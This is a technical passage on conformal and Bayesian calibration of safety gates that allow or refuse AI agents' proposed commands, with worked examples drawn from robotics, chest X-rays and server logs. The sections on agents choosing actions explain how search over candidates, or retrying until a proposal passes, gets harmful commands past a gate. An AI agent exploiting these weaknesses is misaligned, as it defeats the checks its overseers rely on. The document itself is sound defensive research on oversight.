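If no command in the training data deleted a last copy, a representation trained on the company's log is unlikely to distinguish the backup deletion from the harmless ones. Local weighting would then lower the threshold, because the model correctly predicted the outcomes of all the neighbouring commands. The gate would therefore be more likely to allow the deletion than if it used a single threshold for all commands.

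## What changes when an agent chooses the action?

The guarantees so far assume that a new command comes from the same source as the commands in the log. An agent chooses commands for their predicted results, and it may try again after a refusal. Its proposals can therefore be far more dangerous than the logged commands, even if the servers haven't changed. Whether a guarantee still helps depends partly on which probability it limits.

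### Three different probabilities

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 500 of them harmful. The gate allows 1% of the harmful commands and 20% of the safe ones, so it lets through 5 harmful commands and 100 safe ones.

- The false-clearance rate, P(allowed | harmful), is 5/500, or 1%.
- The harm rate among allowed commands, P(harmful | allowed), is 5/105, or about 4.8%.
- The probability of harm from one particular command, P(H = 1 | x), could be almost anything. If the 5 harmful commands are all deletions during a migration, and the gate allowed no other deletions of that kind, then every one that got through did harm.

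A low false-clearance rate doesn't guarantee a low harm rate among allowed commands, because the harm rate also depends on what the agent proposes. With the same gate, the harm rate varies as follows.

| Harmful share of proposals | Harmful share of allowed commands |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% |

### A shield for a pouring robot

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a guarantee on the false-clearance rate for a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle. The bottle may be empty or full of rice, and spilling more than five grains counts as harm. A latent world model, which compresses sensor data into a list of numbers and predicts how they will change, simulates each planned movement. A classifier estimates the probability of a spill at every simulated step.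 If the highest estimate is below a threshold, a shield allows the movement. Otherwise, the arm stops.

To set the threshold, Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials in which the robot tilted a full bottle until it spilled. They recorded the model's highest estimate for each movement that caused a spill. The conformity score is one minus that estimate. At α = 0.12, the threshold is the 6th lowest of the 50 estimates. If a new spill is exchangeable with the old ones, its estimate falls below the threshold with probability at most 6/51, or 11.8%.

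One of the tested models used only a camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The camera can show rice falling out but not whether the bottle is full.

| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Pours allowed with a full bottle | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Pours allowed with an empty bottle | 9 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Spills among allowed pours | 7 of 16 (44%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |

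Both shields allowed 14% of the harmful pours (95% confidence interval 6% to 27%), which is consistent with the 12% target. But an allowed pour was more than twice as likely to spill with the camera-only shield, which could hardly distinguish full bottles from empty ones and met its target by refusing nearly every pour. Half of the test bottles were full, so allowing pours at random would give a 50% harm rate, little worse than the camera-only shield's 44%. If 90% of the bottles had been full and each shield had allowed the same proportions of full and empty bottles, the harm rates would be about 88% for the camera-only shield and 68% for the other.

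The threshold doesn't bound the actual risk of harm either. The camera-only model had estimated a spill probability below 2% for every movement in the 16 pours it allowed, but 7 of those pours spilled.

This type of calibration is useful for a gate because it needs only harmful examples, and the false-clearance rate stays the same if the agent proposes harmful actions more often, as long as the kinds of harmful action stay the same. In the experiment, the calibration and test movements came from a controller trained to spill the bottle. A controller that tilted the bottle differently could cause spills that are harder for the model to predict, and the 12% limit would no longer apply.

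### How choosing breaks exchangeability

Suppose an agent has to free disk space, and each command it considers has an independent 1% chance of being the deletion of a live database. In the company's log, 1% of such commands did harm. The agent generates 50 candidates and proposes the one that frees the most space. If a live database is always larger than the other files, the agent proposes to delete one whenever the list contains one, which has probability

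1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

Each candidate has the same risk as a logged command, but the one the agent proposes is about 40 times as likely to do harm. With the gate from the first example, the harm rate among allowed commands rises from 0.05% to 3.2%. This assumes the gate still catches 99% of harmful proposals, although it may have rarely encountered the kind the agent now favours.

Choosing by estimated safety causes a different problem. Suppose an agent can carry out a task by 100 methods, each with a true risk of 6%, and the company has tested each one 50 times. A method that did no harm in its tests gets a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8%, slightly below the true risk. Any given method has a 4.5% chance (0.94⁵⁰) of doing no harm in its tests, so each bound is valid at the 95% level. But there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 100 does no harm in its tests. If the agent picks the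 method with the lowest bound, that bound is wrong 99% of the time.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias for policies, the rules by which an agent chooses actions. Estimating the risk of each candidate policy and deploying the most ambitious one that looks safe favours policies whose risk estimates are too low. Earlier conformal methods can give valid prediction sets for a fixed policy, but using those sets to choose the policy creates a further dependence on the data, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

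Even gradual policy improvement can shift the distribution of scores. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a robot controller changes from one episode to the next, so a threshold calibrated under one policy isn't directly valid for the next. The method adds an offset to account for the difference between the two score distributions. This requires a known limit on how much a policy change can affect the scores.

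### Proposing until something passes

An agent can also get a harmful command past a gate by making many proposals. If each harmful proposal has an independent 1% chance of clearance, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

It is 9.6% for ten proposals and above 99.99% for 1,000. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the gate's weaknesses.

Treating the proposals as independent is a simplification. If the 100 proposals are near-copies and always get the same verdict, the chance of a false clearance stays at 1%. If the gate's errors never overlap, so that exactly one version always gets through, the chance is 100%. However the verdicts are related, the chance of at least one false clearance among k proposals is at most kα. A company could therefore cap the number of attempts per task. With five attempts and α = 0.01, the chance is at most 5%.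 To get the same limit for 100 attempts, the company would need α = 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 harmful calibration cases.

Retrying also makes tasks more likely to end in harm. In the example where half of the proposals are harmful, the gate refuses 89.5% of proposals, so an agent that makes one attempt per task does harm in only 0.5% of tasks. If the agent keeps drawing new proposals until one passes, every task ends with an allowed command, and 4.8% of tasks end in harm. The false-clearance rate is 1% in both cases.

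### Keeping the agent close to a safe policy

Prinster and colleagues use the one part of the change that the agent knows exactly, which is how often each policy would choose each action. Let π₀ be a policy with an acceptable safety record and π the new one, and let ℓ(x, a) be the loss from action a when the agent faces x. (Here x describes the state of the world without the action.) The expected loss under the new policy is then

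E_π[ℓ(X, A)] = E_π₀[ (π(A | X) / π₀(A | X)) · ℓ(X, A) ].

For example, suppose the old policy clears temporary files 90% of the time, with a 0.1% risk, and deletes old backups 10% of the time, with a 2% risk. Its overall risk is 0.29%. If the new policy chooses each action half of the time, each logged backup deletion gets a weight of 5 and each logged file clearing a weight of about 0.56. The weighted average gives the new policy's risk, 1.05%, without anyone having to run it.

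The method limits this ratio to a value β, so the new policy can't favour any action much more than the old one did. Conformal calibration on the old policy's data determines how large β can be while keeping the expected loss at or below α. The resulting policy is a mixture of the two, which the agent can follow by sampling actions and rejecting some. Prinster and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee and test the method on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the design task, a moderate limit on risk improved the results because the agent tried fewer infeasible molecules.

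This is a sound way to let an agent move gradually away from familiar behaviour, but it requires known action probabilities and an environment that stays the same. An action that the old policy never takes has an infinite ratio, so no finite β allows it. The guarantee also limits only the average loss over all situations and actions, so a policy can meet it while taking an action that is certain to do harm, if it takes that action rarely enough.

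### Coverage for selected cases

Selection-conditional coverage applies the coverage requirement only to the cases that some rule selects:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X selected) ≥ 1 − α.

If the gate selects the commands whose prediction set is {no harm}, this limits the harm rate among allowed commands to α. When the selection rule is fixed in advance, the company can calibrate on the logged cases that meet it. If the rule depends on the calibration data, the method has to find the logged cases that the rule would still have selected if each had swapped places with the new case.

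Selection-conditional methods typically guarantee coverage only for the selected cases. Doctors often have to choose between several treatments, and they need to know that each recommendation is reliable when the system makes it.

### From safe on average to safe for each action

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, show how to turn prediction sets into cautious decisions. A decision-maker observes x, chooses an action a(x) and receives a utility u(a, y) that depends on the unknown outcome y. A utility certificate ν(x) is a level of utility that the decision-maker can usually count on:

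P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible, and Kiyani and colleagues prove that a suitable prediction set can achieve this maximum. Given the set C(x), the decision-maker follows the max-min rule and takes the action whose worst utility over the outcomes in the set is highest. If the decision-maker knows only that the sets have marginal coverage, and α is below one half, no other rule has a better worst case.

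*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) uses the following utilities for patients with a chest X-ray. ChatGPT generated the numbers for the earlier work, so they illustrate the method rather than clinical priorities.

| Diagnosis | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
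| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains only COVID-19, the max-min rule chooses quarantine, with a certificate of 10. If it contains COVID-19 and pneumonia, the worst cases are 0, 3, 3 and 7, so the rule chooses additional testing. With this table, every set of two or more diagnoses leads to additional testing.

The certificate holds only on average over patients, so one action can be much less reliable than the others. Zhu and colleagues therefore require it for every action separately:

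P( u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a ) ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

Prediction sets achieve this if their coverage is at least 1 − α among the cases that lead to each action. They may not be the best way, since Zhu and colleagues show that a policy that doesn't have to use prediction sets can sometimes reach a higher average certificate.

A gate fits this framework if x again includes the proposed command and the two actions are to allow or refuse it. If the penalty for harm is large enough, the max-min rule allows a command only when its set is {no harm}. Coverage for the action "allow" then means that at most a share α of allowed commands do harm. In the earlier example, where the gate allowed 200 of 1,000 commands at α = 0.05, at most 10 of the 200 could be harmful, instead of 50.

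### Groups that move during calibration

Calibrating for each action differs from calibrating for named groups because the company can't sort its cases by action beforehand. The action depends on the prediction set, which depends on the thresholds. Suppose too many of the patients sent to quarantine turn out not to have COVID-19. Raising the threshold for quarantine adds pneumonia to some of their sets. The max-min rule then sends those patients to additional testing, which changes both groups and the coverage in each.

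Zhu and colleagues handle this by fitting the thresholds and the groups together:

1. A model estimates the probability of each outcome. For every coverage level t, the method finds the action with the highest utility that the model expects to reach with probability t.
2. Each action gets a weight λₐ, which rewards higher coverage when the method chooses that action. For a given x, the weights determine t, the action and the prediction set. A higher λₐ gives larger sets.
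3. The conformity score of an outcome y for action a is the smallest λₐ at which y enters the set.
4. For a new x and a candidate outcome y, the method adds the pair to the calibration cases and fits all the weights by quantile regression, as Gibbs and colleagues do for named groups, but recomputes every case's action as the weights change.
5. The final set contains y if y belongs to the set produced by its own fit. The method repeats this for each candidate outcome.

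The theorem states that if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then for every action a,

P( Y ∈ C(X) | the max-min rule chooses a ) ≥ 1 − α.

If the cases are also independent draws and the scores are continuous, coverage is at most 1 − α + K/((n + 1)P(a)), where K is the number of actions and P(a) is the probability that the rule chooses a. The argument follows the one for named groups. When the loss is at its minimum, at most a fraction α of the cases assigned to action a have scores above λₐ.

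The published proof has a gap, however. The doctor acts on the final set, which combines the fits for all candidate diagnoses, but the proof groups patients by the action that results from the fit with the true diagnosis, which the doctor doesn't know. The two actions should usually agree when there are many calibration cases, since one extra case hardly affects the fit, but the proof doesn't cover the cases where they differ. The loss can also jump when a case moves from one action to another, and a minimum at a jump may not satisfy the condition the proof relies on. The result is plausible for large samples, but a company shouldn't treat it as an exact certificate for an action the gate rarely chooses.

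### Chest X-rays and film recommendations

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a public database of chest X-rays with the four diagnoses in the table. They used 70% of the images for training, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing, set α = 0.05, and ran the experiment with 40 random seeds. They compared their method with others, including the marginal method from Kiyani and colleagues.

| | Marginal method | Action-conditional method |
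|---|---|---|
| Overall coverage | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Coverage for one action in a stress test | 87.1% | 92.7% |
| Mean set size (out of 4) | 3.252 | 3.373 |
| Critical errors | 3.99% | 0.35% |
| Chose no action | 30.94% | 4.87% |
| Chose antibiotics | 0.68% | 1.11% |
| Chose quarantine | 0% | 2.72% |
| Chose additional testing | 68.38% | 91.31% |

They report that only their method had valid coverage for every action, while the others covered some actions too often and others too rarely. It was also the only method that chose quarantine, which it did in 115 of 4,234 test cases. With about 2,117 calibration images, the theorem's upper limit on coverage is 95.2% for additional testing but above 100% for quarantine, so the theorem doesn't rule out unnecessary caution for quarantine.

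The stress test probably covers patients for whom the method recommended no action. Dividing the critical errors by the share of such patients gives 12.9% for the marginal method and 7.2% for the new one, almost exactly the miss rates in the stress test. If so, about 7% of the people the new method would have sent home were ill. This is clearly better than the marginal method's 13%, but above the 5% that the guarantee permits. A single test set contains about 206 of these patients, so the excess could be due to chance, though that is less likely if the figure is an average over 40 seeds.

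Zhu and colleagues cite the small increase in set size (3.7%) as evidence that the method isn't excessively cautious. Decisions changed much more. The method recommended additional testing for 91% of patients, compared with 68% under the marginal method, and most of the reduction in critical errors came from recommending no action far less often. The set sizes may also be unreliable. Under the max-min rule, the 31.6% of patients for whom the marginal method recommended either antibiotics or no action can have at most one diagnosis in their sets, so that method's mean set size can't exceed 3.05. If the action frequencies are right, the sets grew by at least 10%.

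The second experiment, on film recommendations, is closer to a gate because it has only two actions. The utility of recommending a film is its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it is zero. The new method was again the only one with valid coverage for both actions. It made far fewer critical errors than the marginal method, and its average utility was within 5% of the marginal method's.

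### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem needs a finite list of actions. Zhu and colleagues enlarged the list to ten actions in the X-ray experiment, and the rate of critical errors stayed between 0.21% and 0.35%. Server commands have no finite list, so a company would have to sort them into types, such as deletions and restarts, and the guarantee would then apply to the type. Letting the weight vary smoothly over a continuous range of actions would need a new proof.

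The method also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on what the decision-maker does. This is true of a patient's diagnosis, but whether a database survives depends on the command the agent runs. The agent therefore needs a separate prediction set for each command it could choose. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* points out that 95% coverage for each command doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for the chosen one. Suppose there are 20 commands, and the set for each misses the true outcome 5% of the time. If no two sets miss at once, exactly one is wrong in every situation. If that set always wrongly rules out harm, and the agent chooses its command for that reason, the set for the chosen command is wrong every time. The paper's method instead requires coverage for the chosen command, on average over all situations.

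The theorem also still requires exchangeability. It accounts for how the max-min rule chooses between allowing and refusing, but not for an agent that searches through 50 commands before proposing one, or that proposes new versions until one passes. If the agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced the log, the new case is no longer exchangeable with the logged cases. Unlike the rule from Wang and Dobriban, the max-min rule also ignores how bad the outcomes outside the set are.

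Coverage for each action is still an average over all the situations in which the gate takes that action. In the server example, the gate could allow all 10,000 commands, including the unusual ones with a 90% risk, and still satisfy the guarantee for "allow" at α = 0.01. A separate action for deletions would expose the problem only if harmless deletions didn't outnumber dangerous ones. To clear one proposal from an agent that searches, the company needs a bound for that situation that holds for all possible proposals at once, so that the agent's choice can't invalidate it.

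## Would a correct Bayesian model give coverage in each situation?

A Bayesian model gives a probability of harm for any command an agent could propose, including commands that have never run before. It starts with a set of theories about how situations lead to outcomes, and a prior, which assigns each theory θ a probability. Data D turn the prior π(θ) into a posterior π(θ | D). The posterior predictive is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

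p(y | x, D) = Σ π(θ | D) · p(y | x, θ), summed over all theories θ.

Even if this distribution were correct in every situation, conformal prediction based on it would have correct coverage in every situation only for some conformity scores, and the most obvious score is not one of them.

### Conformal Bayes

Conformal Bayes bases the score on the posterior predictive density and sets the threshold from past cases. The score can be minus the density, since an outcome with a low density fits badly. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, trace the idea to Melluish and colleagues in 2001, followed by Vovk and colleagues in 2005, Wasserman in 2011, and Burnaev and Vovk in 2014. This earlier work covered only models whose posterior has an exact formula. For other models, full conformal prediction would have to repeat a slow simulation for every candidate outcome.

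Fong and Holmes avoid the repetition by reweighting:

1. Fit the model once and draw a large sample of theories from the posterior.
2. Add a candidate outcome y for the new situation x to the data. Weight each sampled theory by the probability it gave to y at x.
3. With these weights, compute the predictive density of every outcome, old and new.
4. Include y in C(x) unless its density is among the lowest fraction α of the n + 1 densities.

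Suppose the posterior puts 95% of its weight on a theory in which deletions of a certain kind have a 0.1% risk of harm, and 5% on one in which the risk is 50%. The predictive probability of harm is then 2.6%. Adding the candidate outcome "harm" to the data raises the second theory's weight to 96% and the predictive probability of harm to 48%. The method compares this new probability with the densities of the old outcomes under the same updated weights. Because it treats all n + 1 cases alike, marginal coverage holds even if both theories are wrong.

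When cases fall into groups, Fong and Holmes combine one threshold per group with a hierarchical model, in which the groups' parameters come from a common distribution. The model can then use data from other groups to help estimate the parameters of groups with few cases. This improves the scores, but each group still needs enough calibration cases of its own.

*The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (Deliu and Liseo, 2025) describes a split version, which needs only one fit. The examples below use this version.

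### What Hoff's result optimises

There is a good argument for the density score, but it concerns the size of the sets. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, considers n past outcomes and a new one, all drawn independently from an unknown distribution P. There are no situations x in this setting. Many conformal methods have exactly the same coverage whatever P is, so one can choose between them by how large their sets are on average. Hoff averages the expected size over the possible distributions, weighted by the prior:

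R(C) = ∫ E_P[ size of C ] π(dP).

Under mild conditions, the posterior predictive density gives the smallest R among all methods with the same coverage. If the n + 1 outcomes are given as an unordered list, each is equally likely to be the newest, whatever P is. A method with constant coverage must therefore accept the same share of outcomes from every such list as candidates for the newest. It keeps its sets small by accepting the outcomes with the highest predictive density given the others in the list.

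In Hoff's example with two normally distributed outcomes, the corresponding region has close to half the area of the standard one when the data agree with the prior. When they disagree, it is larger than the standard one, but coverage is the same in both cases.

Deliu and Liseo describe the density score as optimal among all methods with the same or higher coverage. Hoff claims optimality for conformal prediction only among methods with identical coverage under every P, and among conformal methods whose coverage is constant and at least as high.

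The theorem doesn't address coverage at each x. When situations do vary, minimising the average size works against even coverage.

### One density threshold for two situations

Suppose a command changes a server's response time by a normally distributed amount with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 millisecond in half of all cases and 3 milliseconds in the other half. The model gives the exact distribution in every case, and the log is large enough that calibration adds no error. The prediction set contains every change y with p(y | x) ≥ t, where calibration sets a single threshold t to give 90% coverage overall.

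Let a and b be the half-widths of the two sets, measured in standard deviations. The density must equal t at the edge of both sets. The second distribution is three times as wide, so its density is a third as high at the same number of standard deviations:

e^(−a²/2) = e^(−b²/2) / 3, and therefore b² = a² − 2 ln 3.

Overall coverage is 90% when a ≈ 2.04 and b ≈ 1.41, with 95.9% coverage in the predictable situation and 84.1% in the uncertain one. The table compares these results with those for two other kinds of score, each calibrated to 90% overall.

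| Score | Set, SD = 1 | Set, SD = 3 | Coverage, SD = 1 | Coverage, SD = 3 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the predicted mean | ±3.85 | ±3.85 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 7.69 |
| Density | ±2.04 | ±4.22 | 95.9% | 84.1% | 6.27 |
| Probability-based (next subsection) | ±1.64 | ±4.93 | 90% | 90% | 6.58 |

No method with 90% overall coverage has shorter sets on average than the density score. A millisecond of length adds the most coverage where the density is highest, so the density score minimises average length by lengthening the sets in the predictable situation and shortening them in the uncertain one. The uneven coverage therefore comes from minimising average length, not from any error in the model. Ohn (2026) notes in *Coverage and Shape of Conformal Highest-Density Sets* that a single density level gives coverage that varies with x even when the estimated density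 is exactly right.

The choice of prediction set can change which commands a gate allows. Suppose the gate clears a command only if the whole set lies below 4.5 milliseconds. In the uncertain situation, the density set ends at 4.22 milliseconds, so the gate would clear the command, but the set with 90% coverage ends at 4.93 milliseconds, so the gate would not clear it. The actual chance of a slowdown above 4.5 milliseconds is 6.7%.

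Coverage can be much lower in rare situations. If the uncertain situation made up 5% of cases and had a standard deviation of 10, the threshold would be about 0.061, but the highest density in that situation would be only 0.040. The prediction set there would always be empty, so coverage would be zero, even with a perfect model and 90% coverage overall.

### Scores with the same distribution in every situation

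A density of 0.05 can be far out in the tail in one situation and near the peak in another, but a 5% tail is equally unlikely in every situation. Two methods therefore base their scores on probabilities.

*Distributional conformal prediction* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) uses the predictive cumulative probability F(y | x), the probability of an outcome no larger than y. Its basic score is |F(y | x) − 1/2|, so outcomes in either tail score high.

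Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern (2020), in *CD-split and HPD-split*, use the total probability of the outcomes that are denser than y. With larger scores meaning a worse fit, their HPD-split score is

S(x, y) = P( p(Y′ | x) > p(y | x) | x ),

where Y′ is a random draw from the predictive distribution at x. In the example, a change of 3 milliseconds scores 99.7% in the predictable situation, where it is three standard deviations out, and 68.3% in the uncertain one, where it is one.

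Under the true model, neither score's distribution depends on x. Take the cumulative probability first, and assume that outcomes are continuous. For any u between 0 and 1, let y_u be a value with F(y_u | x) = u. Then

P( F(Y | x) ≤ u | X = x ) = P( Y ≤ y_u | X = x ) = u.

So F(Y | x) is uniform between 0 and 1 in every situation, and the distribution of |F(Y | x) − 1/2| is also the same in every situation. For HPD-split, the same argument applies to the density at the outcome, Z = p(Y | x), which is a random number. The score is one minus the cumulative probability of Z given x, so it is also uniform. This requires a density without flat stretches, because outcomes on a flat stretch would have the same score.

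Equal coverage follows in one line. Let G(s) be the probability that the score of the true outcome is at most s, which is now the same at every x. Then

P( Y ∈ C(x) | X = x, D ) = P( S(x, Y) ≤ q̂ | X = x, D ) = G(q̂),

where D is now the calibration data. Since x doesn't appear on the right, coverage in each situation equals overall coverage, and it is at least 1 − α on average over calibration sets. The impossibility theorem still stands, because this holds only if the model's distribution is the true one, not for every possible distribution.

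This equation holds the calibration data fixed, as a harm bound requires. If the cases are independent, G(q̂) follows the same Beta distribution as overall coverage. The 299 cases needed earlier for 95% confidence in 99% coverage of a single group are therefore enough for every situation at once.

But a company that knew its model was correct wouldn't need those cases. With a correct model, the HPD-split score is uniform in every situation, so a threshold of 1 − α gives coverage of exactly 1 − α in each one. Calibration replaces that exact coverage with coverage that depends on which cases happen to be in the log. Calibration helps protect against a wrong model, but how much coverage it then preserves in each situation is a separate question.

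A single α requires only that the score's 1 − α quantile be the same in every situation, not that the full distributions agree. Conrad and colleagues call such a score pivotal. Conformalized quantile regression, which scores an outcome by how far it lies outside a predicted interval, meets this condition. In the example, with predicted intervals of ±1.64 and ±4.93, the 90% quantile of the score is zero in both situations. If the company kept those intervals but calibrated to 99%, it would have to widen both by the same amount, and coverage would again be uneven.

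The two probability-based scores give the same sets in the example because normal distributions are symmetric. They give different sets for a backup job that either finishes in about five minutes or hangs for an hour. The basic score of Chernozhukov and colleagues produces an interval that can include all the times in between, even if those times almost never occur. HPD-split can return two short intervals. Under the true model, its sets are the smallest that have the required coverage at each x, whereas using the raw density as the score minimises only the average size over all situations.

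### When the outcome is harm or no harm

A gate's outcome is usually binary, so the uniformity proof doesn't apply. With two possible outcomes, a score can take only two values in any situation, and their probabilities depend on the risk.

If the model's probability of harm, h(x), is correct in every situation, it equals P(H = 1 | x), the probability the gate has to bound. The gate can then compare h(x) with the limit. Calibration doesn't improve that comparison and can make the decision worse.

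For example, suppose 95% of commands have a 0.1% risk, 5% have a 10% risk, and the model assigns each command its correct risk. The limit on risk is 1%, so the company sets α = 0.01. As in the example with 19 commands, the score is one minus the probability of the outcome. The scores are distributed as follows.

| Command and outcome | Score | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk, no harm | 0.001 | 94.905% |
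| 10% risk, no harm | 0.1 | 4.5% |
| 10% risk, harm | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% risk, harm | 0.999 | 0.095% |

The first row falls short of 99% and the first two together exceed it, so with a large log the threshold is 0.1. The prediction set for a risky command is then {no harm}, and the gate allows it. Overall coverage is 99.4%, which meets the 99% guarantee. But the gate allows commands with ten times the permitted risk, even though the model's probability of harm was correct for each of them.

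Random tie-breaking restores a uniform score. In Ohn's version of HPD-split, the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each situation. When harm is the less likely outcome, "no harm" scores U(1 − h) and "harm" scores (1 − h) + Uh. The first is spread evenly below 1 − h and occurs with probability 1 − h, and the second is spread evenly above it and occurs with probability h. Together they are uniform at every x. (For discrete outcomes, Izbicki and colleagues note that HPD-split is equivalent to an adaptive method that Romano and colleagues published in 2020.)

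Coverage is now exactly 99% in every situation, but this still isn't what a gate needs. With a threshold of 0.99, the set for a command with a 10% risk excludes "harm" whenever U is above 0.9, which happens a tenth of the time. In general, a command whose risk h is above α passes the gate with probability α/h.

| Rule, with correct risk estimates | Allows commands with a 0.1% risk | Allows commands with a 10% risk |
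|---|---|---|
| Compare h(x) with the 1% limit | always | never |
| Conformal set, one minus probability | always | always |
| Conformal set, random tie-breaking | 99.1% of the time | 10% of the time |

The last rule has a 1% miss rate because the command has a 10% chance of being cleared and a 10% chance of causing harm. A command that passes still has a 10% chance of causing harm, which is ten times too high, and an agent that could trigger a new draw of U could retry until the command passed.

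If the model is correct, you don't need a prediction set for continuous outcomes either. The predictive distribution directly gives the 6.7% chance of a slowdown above 4.5 milliseconds.

### What a credible set guarantees

All of this assumed that the predictive distribution equals the true one at every x. A posterior predictive almost never does with finite data, because it averages over theories that the data haven't ruled out. When statisticians call a Bayesian model correct, they usually mean the weaker condition that the truth is like a random draw from the prior.

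Under that assumption, a credible set has a guarantee of its own. A credible set for the next outcome is any set to which the posterior predictive gives probability at least 1 − α. Deliu and Liseo contrast this with coverage over repeated samples. Written out over the theories, with D again standing for all the data, it means

Σ π(θ | D) · P( Y ∈ C(x) | x, θ ) ≥ 1 − α.

The inequality holds for the data at hand and for each situation, so a safe situation can't compensate for a dangerous one, as it can under marginal coverage. But a set may still fail often under one theory if it does well enough under the rest. Averaging over the data that each theory would produce replaces the posterior with the prior, so coverage at x is at least 1 − α on average over the prior, but not necessarily under every theory.

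Suppose each type of backup job has its own average running time, which differs from the overall mean by θ minutes. Across job types, θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model uses this distribution as its prior. Single runs vary around the job type's average with a standard deviation of 1 minute. After one run that differed from the overall mean by d minutes, the 90% credible interval for the next run's difference from that mean is d/2 ± 2.01 minutes. The model halves d because an unusual run is partly due to chance.

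| Job's true θ | Coverage of the 90% credible interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% |
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 81.4% |
| 3 | 67.6% |

Averaged over the prior, coverage is exactly 90%. If the company runs thousands of job types, about 90% of its intervals for the next runs will be right. But for a job type with θ = 3, about a third of the intervals will be wrong, because the model pulls its predictions towards a mean that doesn't suit that job type.

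The standard interval, d ± 2.33, covers 90% of runs for every θ but is about 15% wider. Hoff's method also covers 90% for every θ, and it uses the prior to make the average width as small as that coverage allows. For linear regression with normal noise, Hoff obtains intervals with exact coverage for every value of the coefficients and at every x. This requires the linear model to be correct, but not the prior.

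Averaging over theories has an advantage when an agent searches. In the earlier example, an agent picked the method with the best record from 100 methods that the company had tested 50 times each. Suppose the prior treats every risk between 0% and 100% as equally likely. A method that did no harm in its tests then has a predictive probability of harm of 1/52, or 1.9%. If risks really vary in this way, 1.9% is the correct average among all methods with that record. It stays correct when the agent picks a method because of its record, since the calculation already takes the record into account. (If the agent knows something that the gate doesn't, its choice is further evidence, and the gate has to condition on that too.)

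In the earlier example, however, every method had a true risk of 6%, so the estimate of 1.9% is less than a third of the true risk. The calculation is correct, but the prior was wrong about how risks vary.

The estimate is still better than the raw harm rate in the tests, which would be zero. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) use this case in *Bayes with No Shame* to show that a predictor that looks sound can do worse than a Bayesian one under every true risk strictly between 0 and 1. They measure performance by log loss, which is infinite when an event with a predicted probability of zero occurs. They also prove that neither optimality in this sense nor efficient, valid coverage guarantees the other.

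For the old backups, suppose the posterior gives 1% to the theory that the directory holds the only copy of a customer database, and 99% to theories in which the deletion is harmless. The predictive probability of harm is 1%, so a gate with a 1% limit allows the deletion. If the prior is right, deletion does harm in 1% of all cases with the same evidence. But if this directory holds the only copy, the deletion is certain to do harm. A more cautious gate could use the highest risk among the theories that remain plausible, instead of their average.

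## How much of that survives when the model is wrong?

Coverage was equal in every situation only because the model's distribution was right in every situation. When the distribution is wrong, conformal calibration still corrects coverage on average, but coverage can remain too high or too low in particular situations.

In the response-time example, the standard deviation is 1 millisecond in half of all cases and 3 milliseconds in the other half. Suppose the model instead assigns a standard deviation of 1 millisecond to every case. Its 90% interval is then always ±1.64 milliseconds, which covers 90% of outcomes in the predictable half but only 42% in the uncertain half, or 66% overall.

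Calibration widens the interval to ±3.85 milliseconds, which brings overall coverage to 90%. Coverage is 99.99% in the predictable situation and 80% in the uncertain one. The distance score in the previous section gave the same interval and coverage. The scores that gave equal coverage under a correct model don't help here, because this model has the same distribution in both situations. Whether they use the density or a probability, they rank outcomes by distance from zero and so produce the same sets as the distance score.

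Calibration also does less for a situation the rarer it is.

| Share of uncertain cases | Calibrated interval | Coverage, SD = 1 | Coverage, SD = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±3.85 | 99.99% | 80% |
| 5% | ±1.77 | 92.4% | 45% |
| 1% | ±1.67 | 90.5% | 42% |

In the last row, coverage in the uncertain situation is about what the uncalibrated model would give. These figures are already for an unlimited log, so more calibration data wouldn't change them.

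### Three sources of error

Min and colleagues prove a bound that separates the possible causes of a coverage error in one situation. It compares the learned score with an ideal score s*, the fixed function that the learned score approaches as training data accumulate. For a score fitted on separate data and a single threshold, the bound has the form

| P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) − (1 − α) | ≤ c_x · [ ε + nδ(ε) + √(log n / n) + | q*(x) − q* | ],

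up to a smaller calibration term.

- ε + nδ(ε) is the score-estimation error. Here δ(ε) limits the probability that the learned score differs from s* by more than ε at any given situation and outcome.
- √(log n / n) is the finite-sample calibration error, which comes from setting the threshold with only n cases.
- | q*(x) − q* | is the intrinsic mismatch. It is the gap between the 1 − α quantile of s* in situation x and the same quantile over all situations together.

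The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution and a score that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. The ideal score must be bounded, and its overall distribution must have a density above some positive minimum wherever scores occur. In each situation, its cumulative distribution must have no jumps and a limited slope. If the score uses the calibration data, replacing one case must hardly change it, and the bound includes extra terms to account for that change.

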